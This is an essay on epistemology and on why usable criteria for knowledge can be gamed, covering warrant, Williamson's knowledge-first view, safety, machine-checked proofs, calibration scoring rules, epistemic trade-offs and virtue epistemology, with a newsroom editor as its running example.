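Modern philosophers often conduct this debate in terms of "warrant", Plantinga's word for whatever turns a true belief into knowledge. Most of them accept that a false belief can be justified in the ordinary sense, but a surprising number of theories imply that a false belief can't have warrant. Goldman's causal theory, for example, requires the fact itself to help cause the belief in an appropriate way, which can't happen if there is no such fact.

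Merricks (1995), in *Warrant Entails Truth*, tried to show that every theory must have this consequence. Suppose I have a warranted but false belief that Jones owns a Ford Escort. I infer that Jones owns a car, and this belief seems warranted too. Unknown to either of us, Jones has just inherited a Honda from an aunt, so my belief that he owns a car is both warranted and true. By the definition of warrant I know it, but clearly I don't. Merricks concludes that my original belief can't have been warranted.

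A fallibilist might reply that the inference doesn't transfer warrant to its conclusion, so Merricks gives a version without an inference. In his example, two situations are as alike as possible, except that in one of them the aunt dies far away and leaves Jones an Escort just before I form my belief that he owns one. My reasons are the same in both. Merricks asks how the death of a distant stranger, unknown to me, could remove the warrant from my belief. If it can't, anybody who allows the belief to be warranted and false must also allow it to be warranted and true by accident, which is a contradiction. He argues that to escape both versions, a fallibilist would have to hold that people can have warranted false beliefs about matters like arithmetic, where the falsehood is necessary, but never about who owns which car.

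Howard-Snyder, Howard-Snyder and Feit (2003), in *Infallibilism and Gettier's Legacy*, reject these arguments, as well as Zagzebski's claim that only a truth-guaranteeing condition can exclude Gettier cases. They propose that a belief is warranted only if it would not be true by accident if it were true. This excludes Gettier cases, in which a belief is true by accident, but a false belief can still meet the condition. In their example, a zookeeper, Fred, accidentally poisons the zoo's only zebra and paints a mule to look like it. Visitors falsely believe that they are looking at a zebra. If there were a zebra in front of them, this would most likely be because Fred had not poisoned the original or had found a replacement, so their belief would not be true by accident.

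Their condition answers Merricks, but it implies that a distant stranger's death can remove my warrant, which he finds incredible. The aunt's bequest makes my belief true by accident, so the belief violates the condition, though the same belief may satisfy it if she lives. Howard-Snyder and colleagues think his intuition is no stronger than the equally natural thought that people can have warranted false beliefs. I find it hard to see how examples could settle the disagreement, since both sides can explain why the other's verdict seems attractive.

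The zebra case matters more for gaming than for this dispute, because the painted mule is a forgery. If the visitors' false belief also meets whatever other conditions warrant requires, it is warranted even though Fred faked the evidence for it. So even if Howard-Snyder and colleagues have solved the Gettier problem without making warrant guarantee truth, their solution allows a forger to produce warranted false beliefs. Anyone who wants a definition that no forger can satisfy still has a reason to require that warrant guarantee truth.

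### Evidence as what a person knows

Timothy Williamson closes the gap by starting from knowledge instead of trying to define it in terms of other things. Williamson (2014) argues in *Knowledge First* that a person's evidence consists of the facts that the person knows. Since nobody can know a falsehood, evidence on this view is always true.

Suppose a newsroom receives a letter in which the minister appears to resign. If the letter is genuine and the editor knows this, her evidence includes the fact that the minister wrote it. If it is a forgery, her evidence is much weaker, such as the fact that a letter has arrived with what looks like the minister's signature. The two letters may look identical to her, but they give her different evidence. The forger has made her think her evidence is better than it is.

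True evidence can still point to a false conclusion, as it did for Dr Jones. Williamson rules out such cases by also claiming that a belief is fully justified if and only if it is knowledge. Someone who believes a falsehood because of a skilful deception may have an excellent excuse, but not a justification. This distinction explains why we don't blame the deceived editor, and it doesn't require us to say that her evidence was good enough.

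According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the usual objection to requiring infallible support is that people rarely if ever have it, so they would know almost nothing. This is a serious problem if the guarantee has to come from something a person can find by introspection, as it did for Descartes. It has less force against Williamson, who lets evidence include ordinary facts about the world, such as the fact that one has hands. Philosophers and scientists were once certain, wrongly, that space obeyed Euclid's geometry. According to Williamson (2022), in *Where Did It Come From?*, this shows that people sometimes misjudge what they know, not that they never have knowledge that guarantees truth.

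If only truth-guaranteeing evidence counts, people can't always tell what their evidence is. Williamson accepts this, and his anti-luminosity argument extends the point to almost every condition a person can be in. He says that we might prefer a kind of evidence that we could always recognise, but that we have no right to expect one. An editor might reasonably reply that she still needs evidence she can always recognise.

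### Sensitivity and safety

Some philosophers have tried to say more about the guarantee by asking what a person would have believed if things had been different. Robert Nozick proposed that knowledge must be sensitive:

If the claim were false, the person would not believe it.

Sensitivity looks very much like what the editor wants. If somebody has arranged the confirmations, she would have believed the story even if it were false, so her belief is not sensitive. A false belief can never be sensitive either, because the person believes it even though it is false.

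Most epistemologists nevertheless reject the condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why with the example of George, who can see his hands. His belief that he has hands is sensitive, because he would have noticed if he had lost them. But his belief that no demon has taken his hands and tricked him into thinking he still has them is not sensitive, because he would hold it even if it were false. The condition therefore implies that George knows he has hands but doesn't know that he isn't a handless victim of a demon. Saul Kripke found another odd result in the fake-barn district. Suppose that all the fake barns are green and all the real ones are red, though the driver doesn't know that colour matters. His belief that he sees a red barn can then be sensitive even though his belief that he sees a barn is not.

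Sosa suggested replacing sensitivity with safety:

In all nearby possibilities in which the person believes the claim, it is true.

The actual situation counts as nearby, so a safe belief must be true. If there is no real risk of demons, George's belief that he isn't the victim of one is safe. But whether a belief is safe depends on which possibilities count as nearby. In an example from Juan Comesaña, Judy is giving everyone correct directions to a Halloween party, but the hosts will move the party if she sees a man called Michael. One guest very nearly came in a realistic Michael costume, and if he had, the directions would have misled him. He didn't, and it seems that he knows where the party is. Defenders of safety have to say how to decide whether the possibility of his wearing the costume is near enough to make his belief unsafe.

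Williamson thinks that knowledge requires safety, but in a 2009 reply to Goldman that the encyclopedia quotes, he wrote that one may have to decide whether somebody knows something before deciding whether the belief is safe. Safety may well describe knowledge correctly, but the editor can't use it to find out which of her sources have knowledge.

### A definition is not always a test

The main objection to every version of the proposal is that an editor could apply it only if she already knew whether the story was true, which is what she was hoping to find out. Nobody can have truth-guaranteeing evidence for a false story, but nobody can follow the rule "print only true stories" by printing a false one either, and that rule would be no help to her for the same reason. The forger can also go on recruiting plausible talkers as before, because he only needs the editor to think he has sufficient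 evidence.

Defenders can answer with Kaplan's point that a definition can be correct without giving anyone more to check. Zagzebski complained that the condition about accidental truth had no practical use. Howard-Snyder and colleagues agreed that it would not help anyone search for knowledge, but denied that this counted against it. The requirement that knowledge be true doesn't help anyone search either, but hardly anybody wants to drop it. The law similarly defines murder by what the killer did and intended, even though juries have to rely on witnesses and fingerprints, so a murderer who deceives a jury still meets the definition.

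I think this answer is right, and such a definition can make a practical difference even when nobody can apply it directly. The Texarkana contractors could defend teaching the answers because their contract defined success as higher scores. If the contract had defined success as what the children learned, the school would still have needed a test, but the contractors would have lost their excuse. Likewise, when a forgery comes to light, an editor who accepts the strict definition must say that she never had sufficient evidence, while one who thinks that two sources are sufficient by definition can say that she had it and was unlucky.

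But the sceptic's argument was about usable criteria, and an editor who adopts a truth-guaranteeing definition still needs a usable criterion. To refute the sceptic, a defender of the definition has to find a usable criterion that itself guarantees truth.

### Machine-checked proof

Mathematics has truth-guaranteeing evidence in the form of proofs checked by a proof assistant, a program such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle. The user writes a theorem and a detailed proof in a formal language. A fairly small part of the program, called the kernel, checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules. If the axioms are true, the rules never lead from truth to falsehood, and the kernel applies them correctly, then every statement it accepts is true.

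For example, take the claim that the sum of two odd numbers is even. Any two odd numbers have the form 2a + 1 and 2b + 1, where a and b are whole numbers. Their sum is

(2a + 1) + (2b + 1) = 2(a + b + 1),

which is twice a whole number. The kernel can check each step of this without any opinion about whether the theorem is true. Somebody who wants it to accept that the sum of two odd numbers is odd may know exactly how the kernel works, and may submit a million attempts, but no sequence of valid steps leads there. Flooding the checker wastes computing time without letting a single false theorem through.

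So in this domain, the sceptic is wrong to assume that people can always meet a usable criterion even when the claim is false. The kernel is like the carpenter who checks angles by measuring sides. It checks something other than the theorem's truth, but logic guarantees that any theorem that passes is true. Aiming at the criterion does no harm, because the only way to meet it is to find a proof.

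The difference from ordinary methods can be large. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which states that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the way grocers stack oranges. The proof relied on long computer calculations. After several years the referees reported that they were 99% certain it was correct but could not check all of it. Hales then led a project, completed in 2014, to write the proof in a form that proof assistants could verify.

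A pass certifies only that the theorem is true, and an institution may want to certify something else. A student who copies a proof from a friend will pass even if he doesn't understand a line of it. This matters to an examiner testing the student's understanding, though not to journal editors who only want to know whether the theorem is true.

The program itself can also fail. Developers have found kernel bugs that allowed proofs of false statements, and somebody could hand out a tampered copy that accepts everything. A person who runs a valid proof through a tampered copy is in a Gettier case, because their belief is true but the copy would have accepted an invalid proof too. Authors can also add their own axioms, including the statement they were supposed to prove. These problems are manageable, because Lean can list every axiom that a proof depends on, and a reader who distrusts one checker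 can run the proof through another written by different people.

It is harder to tell whether the formal statement means what people take it to mean. Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose someone submits a theorem with that wording, but the file defines a prime as any odd number. The theorem is then trivial, because every even number is 1 plus an odd number. The kernel will rightly accept the proof, even though it shows nothing about primes.

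Honest authors can make subtler mistakes of this kind. When Lean subtracts one natural number from another, it gives 0 if the true answer is negative, so 2 − 3 equals 0. Its main mathematical library also sets 1 ÷ 0 equal to 0. These conventions are convenient and harmless to people who know about them, but a formula that relies on them may not mean what it would in a textbook. An author can also include assumptions that contradict each other. No object can then satisfy them all, so the theorem is vacuously true.

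No kernel can detect these errors, because it has no access to what the author meant. A person has to read the statement and every definition it relies on, and decide whether it says what the author claims. This judgement is fallible, and someone can try to exploit it. But it is usually much easier than checking the proof, because the reader can ignore thousands of lines of argument.

For claims about the world, the same difficulty affects the assumptions as well as the statement. The editor could easily obtain a machine-checked proof that the minister will resign if both her sources are telling the truth about it, but she would still have to find out whether they are.

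## The proposal to make honest reporting the best strategy

If the editor can't find evidence that guarantees the truth, she may still be able to remove the incentive to lie. She could ask a source how likely he thinks the story is to be true and score his answer once the truth is known, rather than judge whether his evidence is good enough. With the right kind of score, even a source who cares only about scoring well does best by stating the probability he actually believes.

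### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule gives a forecaster a loss that depends on the probability he reported and on what then happened. Qiao and Zhao (2025), in *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, call a scoring rule proper if reporting the true probability minimises the expected loss. A well-known example is the Brier score, which squares the difference between the report and the outcome:

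loss = (r − y)²

Here r is the reported probability, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose a source believes there is a 70% chance that the minister will resign by Friday. If he reports 0.7, his expected loss under the Brier score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. His expected loss would be higher if he pretended to have no idea or to be certain. The table compares the Brier score with a score that looks just as reasonable, the absolute difference between the report and the outcome.

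| Report | Expected squared loss | Expected distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Under the plain distance score, the source does best by claiming to be certain. The choice of score matters because an editor who used this one would teach all her sources to exaggerate their certainty.

The Brier score works because the expected loss of someone who believes p and reports r is

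(r − p)² + p(1 − p).

The first term is the penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only if the source reports what he believes. The second term reflects how uncertain the event is, and nothing he says can change it.

The penalty for a small lie is small. Reporting 75% instead of 70% adds only 0.0025 to the expected loss. Someone who invents a story, thinks it has a 1% chance of being true and reports 95% adds about 0.88, close to the largest loss the score allows. But this deters him only if he cares about his score, and someone who wants to get one false story into the paper may not plan to submit another.

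The second term also makes the Brier score hard to interpret. A forecaster who knows that a coin is fair, and says so, is penalised 0.25 on every toss, however many he forecasts. Somebody who says 50% about perfectly predictable events gets the same score. Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues (2024) therefore say in *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* that proper scoring rules are not complete. In a complete measure, the average penalty for correct probabilities shrinks towards zero as the record grows.

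### Calibration

An editor who looks through a source's record may want to know whether she can take his numbers at face value. He is calibrated if, for every probability he uses, he is right that often. For example, when he says 70%, he is right 70% of the time.

The usual measure of how far someone falls short of this is the expected calibration error, or ECE. For each probability p that the forecaster has used, it takes the gap between p and the frequency f with which those events happened. It then averages the gaps, giving more weight to the probabilities he used more often:

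ECE = sum over p of (n ÷ T) × |f − p|

Here n is the number of times he reported p, and T is the total number of forecasts. Suppose a source says 70% about ten stories, of which six are true, and 20% about thirty stories, of which twelve are true. The gaps are 0.1 and 0.2, so his ECE is 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.175.

A more accurate forecaster can be worse calibrated. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, imagine a series of events that alternately happen and don't happen. A forecaster who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated. One who says 75% for each event that happens and 25% for each that doesn't is closer to the truth every time, and his average Brier loss is 0.0625 instead of 0.25. But his expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.25 instead of zero, because the events he called 75% likely always happened and those he called 25% likely never did.

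So a forecaster can sometimes improve his calibration by discarding information. In another of their examples, the true probabilities are spread evenly between one third and two thirds. If these are patients' risks, a doctor who knows each one exactly and reports it honestly gives practically every patient a different number. ECE then compares each number with a single outcome, either 0 or 1, so her error is at least one third, however many patients she sees. A colleague who says 50% about everyone gets an error that shrinks towards zero as the number of patients grows.

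Measures that group similar forecasts together reduce this problem without removing it. Hartline and colleagues prove that under the standard measures, replacing all of a forecaster's reports with their average never increases the error, whatever the outcomes turn out to be. (A forecaster who knows nothing whatever can also pass some calibration tests, by a less obvious method.)

### How a forecaster can repair his record

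A forecaster who learns the outcomes as he goes has another way to cheat. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) simplifies an example from Haghtalab and colleagues. The forecasts come in three equal blocks. The events in the first block are like tosses of a fair coin, those in the second never happen, and those in the third always happen. The forecaster knows this pattern in advance.

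Suppose each block has 100 events. An honest forecaster reports 50% throughout the first block, 0% throughout the second and 100% throughout the third. If 56 of the first 100 events happen, his 50% forecasts are off by 0.06. They make up a third of the record, so his ECE is 0.02.

A strategic forecaster also starts by saying 50%. When he sees that 56 events have happened, he keeps saying 50% for the first 12 events of the second block, which he knows won't happen. He has now said 50% 112 times, and the event happened 56 times. He reports honestly from then on, and his ECE is zero. If fewer than half of the first events had happened, he could have corrected his record the same way with events from the third block, which always has enough of them.

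The strategic forecaster has a perfect score because he said 50% about twelve things he knew to be false. Under the Brier score, each of these lies would have received a penalty of 0.25.

Haghtalab and colleagues made the first systematic study of which calibration measures reward dishonest forecasts. They found that all existing measures do, except those that simply apply a proper scoring rule. The problem is not limited to contrived examples. One measure they studied is smooth calibration error, which avoids treating 70% and 71% as unrelated forecasts. For any series of independent events whose probabilities all stay clear of 0 and 1, an honest forecaster's total error on this measure grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of forecasts, while a strategic forecaster can keep the total far smaller.

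The proposed remedy is to calculate the error on a random selection of the forecasts, leaving each one out with probability one half, and to average over all possible selections. This makes it harder for a forecaster to offset his mistakes with lies, because a selection may include one without the other. Lying can still lower his expected error under this measure, but an honest forecaster's expected error is at most a fixed multiple of the lowest that anyone could achieve.

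Qiao and Zhao found that honesty can also conflict with another goal of a calibration measure, limiting how much people can lose by acting on the forecasts. People often act on thresholds, for instance by taking an umbrella if the chance of rain is above 50%, so a tiny change in a forecast can change what they do. Qiao and Zhao proved that if a complete measure always limits these losses, an honest forecaster will in some cases get a much larger error than a dishonest one. The conflict largely disappears if small random disturbances affect the true probabilities, as they plausibly do in practice.

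### The averaged two-bin error

In August 2025 Hartline and colleagues published a calibration measure under which honesty is exactly optimal, provided that the forecaster submits all his forecasts before he learns any outcomes. They call it the averaged two-bin calibration error, and it works as follows:

1. Choose a cut-off q at random between 0 and 1, and divide the forecasts into those below q and those at or above it.
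2. In each group, add up the differences r − y and square the total.
3. Add the two squares and divide by T².
4. Average the result over all values of q.

As a formula:

error = average over q of [(sum of r − y where r < q)² + (sum of r − y where r ≥ q)²] ÷ T²

If two independent events have probabilities 0.2 and 0.8, a forecaster who reports these numbers has an expected error of 0.08. If he exaggerates and reports 0 and 1, his expected error rises to 0.10.

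To see why he can't do better than 0.08, consider one group of forecasts. If the events are independent, the expected square of the total is

(sum of r − p)² + sum of p(1 − p).

The second term is the variance of the number of events that happen. Variances of independent events add up, so when the measure combines the two groups, this term includes each event's variance once. The forecaster can move an event between groups by changing his report, but this doesn't change the total. He can only affect the first term, which is zero if he reports honestly. Ordinary binned measures divide by the size of each group, so their variance term depends on the grouping, and a forecaster can gain by putting everything in one large group.

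Lumping forecasts together no longer helps, although it doesn't hurt in this small example. Someone who reports 0.5 for both events also gets 0.08, because his two errors cancel. Honesty is strictly better when the forecaster must choose a method before he knows which cases he will get, since the mix will usually differ from the average.

The variance term is never more than 1 ÷ 4T, or 0.00025 for a thousand forecasts, so the measure doesn't penalise honest people for unpredictable events as the Brier score does. It also detects miscalibration that often wouldn't show up if all the forecasts were put in a single group. Suppose a source says 90% about claims of which 70% are true, and 10% about equally many claims of which 30% are true. The errors cancel over the whole record, but not when the cut-off falls between 10% and 90%.

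Independence is a strong assumption in a newsroom, because ten stories from the same leaked document will tend to be true or false together. The variance of the total then no longer equals the sum of the variances, so the proof that honesty is optimal doesn't apply.

### Why forecasts made in sequence are harder to score

When forecasts are made in sequence, the forecaster can choose a new error to cancel earlier ones. Hartline and colleagues left open whether any calibration measure could make honesty exactly optimal in this setting. In August 2026 Gokul and colleagues proved that no measure can if it is both complete and sound, where a sound measure keeps giving a positive error to miscalibrated forecasts however long the record becomes. The result needs both conditions, because honesty is optimal under the Brier score, which isn't complete, and under a measure that gives everyone zero,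 which isn't sound.

In the argument, a forecaster predicts ten tosses of a fair coin and then ten events that are certain to happen. There is a 1 in 1,024 chance that all ten tosses come up tails. An honest forecaster's record then looks badly miscalibrated, because he gave heads a 50% chance ten times and it never came up, even though he then said 100% ten times and was right every time. If he instead keeps saying 50% for the certain events, his record contains twenty forecasts of 50%, and exactly half of those events happened. A measure that can tell calibrated records from miscalibrated ones should give this record the lower error. So the forecaster can lower his average error by planning to be honest unless all ten tosses come up tails, and to lie if they do. His error is lower in that case and the same as an honest forecaster's in every other.

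This version assumes that the measure ignores the order of the forecasts. The full proof drops that assumption by comparing two kinds of record. In the calibrated kind, the forecaster says 50% about every toss of a fair coin. In the miscalibrated kind, he says 50% when the coin will come up tails and 100% when it will come up heads. If the record is long enough, a complete and sound measure must give the miscalibrated kind a higher error on average. The proof then turns the calibrated kind into the miscalibrated kind one forecast at a time. The only change a step can make is to raise the report about an event that happened from 50% to 100%, and at least one step must raise the average error. So after some history, saying 50% about an event that is certain to happen must give a lower expected error than saying 100%. Gokul and colleagues then describe a series of independent events in which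 that history can occur and the next event is certain. In that series, a forecaster who lies only at that point has a lower expected error than an honest one.

The gain from this lie is tiny because the history almost never occurs. Gokul and colleagues prove that a well-designed measure can keep all such gains tiny. They start with smooth calibration error, subtract an allowance for chance, and count anything below the allowance as zero. An honest forecaster's error rarely exceeds the allowance, so he has almost nothing to gain by lying. They then add the Brier score with a small weight, which gives every forecaster some unavoidable loss and so keeps the gain from lying small as a proportion of the total loss. That proportion shrinks almost exponentially as the record grows, whereas the earlier measure by Haghtalab and colleagues only kept an honest forecaster's expected loss within a fixed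 multiple of the lowest achievable.

In practice this nearly cancels the impossibility result, but only for long records. The designer must choose how quickly the allowance shrinks, and a faster rate weakens the guarantee of honesty. With a middle setting, the allowance is 1 divided by the fourth root of T. For a million forecasts it is about 0.03, which might suit a weather service, but for 300 forecasts it is 0.24. If a source said 90% about each of 300 stories and 70% of them were true, his smooth calibration error would be 0.2. That is below the allowance, so the calibration part of the measure would not penalize him.

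### What the scores leave out

Even if a score makes honesty exactly optimal, the editor learns only what a source believes. Hartline and colleagues point out that a forecaster's own probabilities may differ from the true ones. The two bystanders who misread the same number plate will honestly report that they are almost certain, and so will the people the publicist picked because they already believed his rumour. William, who is convinced for no reason that his coin will land tails, will report 100%. If he does this regularly, he will lose 0.5 per toss on average, twice as much as someone who says 50%, and the editor will learn to ignore him. A long record shows her how well a source usually does, but she can't tell from it whether he knows what he is telling her today.

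Scoring also requires someone to observe the outcome, and for many stories nobody ever does. The editor could settle those cases with her two-source rule, but she would then be rewarding people for predicting what two sources will say, which is easy for anyone who can arrange the confirmations.

Prizes for coming first create a different problem, because honest reporting minimizes a source's expected loss under a proper scoring rule but doesn't always maximize his chance of beating other sources. Suppose two sources both believe that the minister has a 70% chance of resigning, and the newspaper will pay whichever of them has the lower Brier loss. If both report 0.7, they tie. If one reports 0.71 instead, he adds only 0.0001 to his expected loss and wins outright if the minister resigns, which he thinks is 70% likely.

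A source may also be able to influence the event. If he holds a letter that would force the minister out, he can leak it, report 100%, and reduce his expected loss from 0.21 to zero. His report is honest, and he knows it is true. But the editor's scoring system has rewarded him for causing an event, when she wanted him to tell her about events. Holmes made Watson right in a similar way, by kicking Dr Hubble.

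If sources can choose their questions, they can get excellent scores without knowing anything useful. A man who forecasts only that the sun will rise has a Brier loss of zero, while an expert who correctly gives hard cases a 70% chance averages 0.21. The comparison is fair only if both answer the same questions, but real sources tend to offer whatever stories they have.

### Trading one false belief for many true ones

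The forecaster decides what to report given their beliefs, and philosophers have asked a similar question about which beliefs to hold. Many hold that what we ought to believe depends on how well our beliefs serve the goals of believing truths and avoiding falsehoods. If so, a person might do well to accept one false belief in exchange for many true ones.

Berker (2013), in *Epistemic Teleology and the Separateness of Propositions*, discusses a case that goes back to Roderick Firth. A scientist has thought hard about whether God exists and concluded that he doesn't. She needs a grant from a religious organisation that funds only believers, and she is such a bad liar that she will have to believe in God to get it. The grant would let her replace a great many false beliefs with true ones. Most people would agree that this doesn't make it epistemically rational or justified for her to believe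 in God.

Hilary Greaves devised a case in which we can calculate the benefit. Konek and Levinstein retell it in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory* (2017). Emily is walking through a garden and can see a child playing in front of her. Ten more children are in a summerhouse, and they can read her mind. If her degree of belief that there is a child in front of her is x, each of the ten will come out to play with probability 1 − 0.5x. Emily has to choose x and how strongly to believe that each of the ten will come out.

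If she believes her eyes, x is 1 and each child has a 50% chance of coming out. The best she can do is to believe this to degree 0.5 for each child, with an expected Brier loss of 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. If she can get herself to deny that there is a child in front of her, x is 0. She loses 1 for that belief, but all ten children are sure to come out, so she can be certain and right about each of them. Her total loss is 1. In general, her lowest expected loss is

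1 + 3x − 1.5x²,

which rises all the way from x = 0 to x = 1, so even a little respect for her own eyesight costs her accuracy. Konek and Levinstein note that the bribe doesn't pay on every measure of accuracy, but that for any measure someone could construct a similar case in which it does.

The Brier score is still proper here, since Emily does best by matching her report to the chances once they are fixed. The problem is that she can influence the chances, as could the source who was able to leak the letter.

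Berker thinks such cases refute the whole approach of deriving what we should believe from the value of true beliefs. Critics of utilitarianism complain that it ignores the separateness of persons when it allows a doctor to kill one patient and use the organs to save five others. Berker makes a parallel complaint that epistemologists who take this approach ignore the separateness of propositions. He argues that whether someone is justified in believing one thing never depends on how that belief would affect the truth of her other beliefs. He regards this principle as firmer than its counterpart in ethics, since almost everybody accepts that some trade-offs between people are permissible.

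Berker considers two ways to avoid the objection. One is to stop counting true beliefs that a belief merely causes, such as the discoveries that the scientist's belief in God would lead to. The other is to count only what a person believes now, which excludes the discoveries because they come later. Berker finds no good motive for either restriction apart from avoiding the objection, and he argues that neither deals with every case. The restriction to present beliefs also fits badly with how people think things through, which takes time and aims at a correct belief later on.

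Konek and Levinstein give a reason for ignoring what beliefs cause. They borrow an example from Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a man goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If butter is on the list and he buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did, whereas if the detective then writes down butter, the mistake is in her record. An action is good if it changes the world in the right way, but a belief, like the detective's record, is good if it fits the world as it is. So if all Emily wants is accuracy, taking the bribe may be her best action, although it leaves her in an irrational state of mind. Even after taking it, she could see that a more accurate set of beliefs existed, the same ones with the child in front of her added, but she couldn't adopt it without changing what the other children do.

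Christian Piller questions the analogy with ethics. Each person deserves our respect and can complain about how we treat them, but it would be odd to think the same of a proposition. He offers this as a caution, not a refutation, since Berker needn't suppose that we owe anything to propositions. *Tradeoffs, Self-Promotion, and Epistemic Teleology* separates cases like the scientist's from cases in which a belief promotes its own truth. An editor will recognise the second kind too, because a prominent report that a bank is about to fail can make it fail.

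Konek and Levinstein's distinction is a plausible answer to Greaves. It also gives Berker the motive he said was missing, but it doesn't answer the cases that he thinks remain a problem despite it. It is less useful to an institution that scores reports, because submitting a report is an action, and people choose actions for their consequences. Suppose a source tells an editor forty true things with complete certainty, then uses his reputation to plant one invented story. His average Brier loss is 1 ÷ 41, or about 0.02. An honest colleague who says 90% about stories that turn out to be true 90% of the time averages 0.09. The source would have scored even better without the lie, but he still has a better record than his colleague, and the invented story may be the one that the editor most needed to get right.

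## The proposal to judge the knower instead of the evidence

The source who told forty truths and then planted a lie had an excellent record, and nothing in it could have warned the editor. She needed to know about his character, so she might stop grading evidence and forecasts and ask instead what sort of person is bringing her the story. Virtue epistemology, a group of theories that explain knowledge by the abilities or character of the person who has it, gives this idea a philosophical basis.

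### Knowledge as success through ability

Virtue epistemologists explain what makes a belief good in terms of what makes someone a good thinker, whereas many other theories of knowledge define good beliefs first and then count people as good thinkers if they tend to form them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Epistemology*, many virtue epistemologists agree that to know something is to believe the truth because of one's intellectual virtue.

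Ernest Sosa, whose work in the early 1980s began the modern movement, compares a belief to an archer's shot. A shot is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if it shows the archer's skill, and apt if it hits the target because of that skill. If one gust of wind blows a skilful shot off course and another blows it back, the shot is accurate and adroit but not apt. Similarly, a belief is accurate if it is true, adroit if it comes from a competent thinker, and apt if it is true because of that competence. Sosa identifies knowledge with apt belief, which handles Gettier cases well. Mary's eyesight is good and her belief that her husband is in the living room is true, but her eyesight isn't the reason it is true, so the belief isn't apt.

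Virtue epistemologists disagree about which virtues matter. Sosa and John Greco emphasise faculties such as eyesight and memory. Linda Zagzebski emphasises character traits such as open-mindedness, and defines knowledge as true belief that arises out of acts of intellectual virtue. Jason Baehr argues that even theories based on faculties need to include some of these traits, because courage or perseverance sometimes helps explain how a person reached the truth, as when a reporter uncovers a fraud despite months of threats.

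### What the gamer lacks

On this view, someone who games a rule succeeds through the wrong trait. The man who arranges two confirmations is skilled at getting people to confirm his story. Even if the story happens to be true, he doesn't know it, because his skill had nothing to do with finding that out. Arranging more confirmations wouldn't change that. Similarly, an archer who walks up to the target and pushes an arrow into the bullseye hasn't shown that she can shoot.

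A bad motive needn't matter either, at least on Sosa's version. A reporter who checks her facts only because she wants a prize still knows what she has competently checked. To gain that competence, she has to become good at finding out the truth, which is what people wanted from her.

This account has more trouble with what people learn from others. In an example from Jennifer Lackey, Morris arrives at the station in Chicago and asks the first adult he sees for directions to the Sears Tower. The passer-by knows the city well and gives him perfect directions. Morris seems to know where the tower is, but the passer-by's ability explains this far better than his own. Sosa replies that Morris deserves partial credit, like a quarterback whose touchdown pass also shows the competence of the team. Greco adds that hearers use their own abilities when they judge whether a speaker is competent and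 sincere. Lackey answers that if so little credit is enough, people in Gettier cases will qualify too, and if knowledge requires more, people will know much less from testimony than they seem to.

Whoever is right about Morris, he would probably have followed a confident liar just as readily. An editor has to avoid that mistake, so she needs the ability that Greco describes. Edward Craig, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, thought that people have a concept of knowledge so that they can flag reliable informants. The source with forty true stories was probably very good at finding things out, but a good informant also needs virtues that help other people acquire knowledge, such as honesty. Jason Kawall complains that virtue epistemologists have neglected these and concentrated on virtues that help a person acquire knowledge.

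So the editor has to find out which of her sources are both able and honest. She can't see these qualities directly, so she needs something she can check, and the sceptic will say this is just another proxy.

### Asking people about themselves

Psychologists have tried to measure one such virtue, intellectual humility, which is roughly a willingness to recognise the limits of what one knows. The simplest method is to ask people. *Development and validation of a multi-dimensional measure of intellectual humility* (Alfano, Iurino and colleagues, 2017) presents a questionnaire of 22 statements, such as "I appreciate being corrected when I make a mistake", which people rate from 1 to 7. The statements cover open-mindedness, modesty, corrigibility (willingness to be corrected) and engagement (interest in unfamiliar ideas).

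A psychological scale has good internal consistency if people who agree with one item tend to agree with related items. Researchers often express this as a number, where 1 is perfect. *Distinct Burnout Profiles in Physicians* (2026) reports respectable figures of 0.73 to 0.76 for three of the four parts of a scale translated into Romanian. But consistency doesn't protect against faking, because someone who always picks the flattering answer will be extremely consistent.

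Alfano and his co-authors note that a person who claims to be humble probably isn't, and they tried to avoid wording that would invite the claim. They also asked acquaintances of some participants to rate them on the same statements. The acquaintances had known the participants for 14 years on average. The table gives the average self-ratings and acquaintance ratings for these 89 participants, and the correlation between the two, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

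| Part of the scale | Correlation | Average self-rating | Average rating by acquaintances |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open-mindedness | 0.34 | 5.78 | 5.44 |
| Modesty | 0.47 | 4.12 | 4.07 |
| Corrigibility | 0.29 | 4.96 | 4.83 |
| Engagement | 0.28 | 5.10 | 4.83 |

The correlation is between 0.4 and 0.6 for most personality traits, and only modesty reaches that range. People also rated themselves significantly higher than their acquaintances did on open-mindedness and engagement.

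In a separate sample of 980 people, Alfano and colleagues used a test of over-claiming, which asks people which names and concepts they recognise from a list that includes invented ones. People who scored higher for open-mindedness claimed to recognise fewer of the invented items, but the correlation was only −0.16. Open-mindedness correlated more strongly, at 0.37, with a measure of how far people try to make a good impression. This doesn't prove that the high scorers were lying, because someone with real virtues might honestly give flattering answers on both questionnaires. But if an employer used the scale to choose staff, applicants would have a much stronger reason to distort their answers than these volunteers had.

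How people behave in an argument may be better evidence. Hanel, Roy and colleagues (2023), in *Using self-affirmation to increase intellectual humility in debate*, recorded 303 people discussing university tuition fees in small groups for 15 minutes. Linguists gave participants credit for engaging with what others said, and marked them down for using words like "obviously" and for agreeing with everything. The linguists agreed closely with one another, but their scores had almost no correlation with how humble participants had said they were on a different questionnaire (−0.07 to 0.05 across its four parts).

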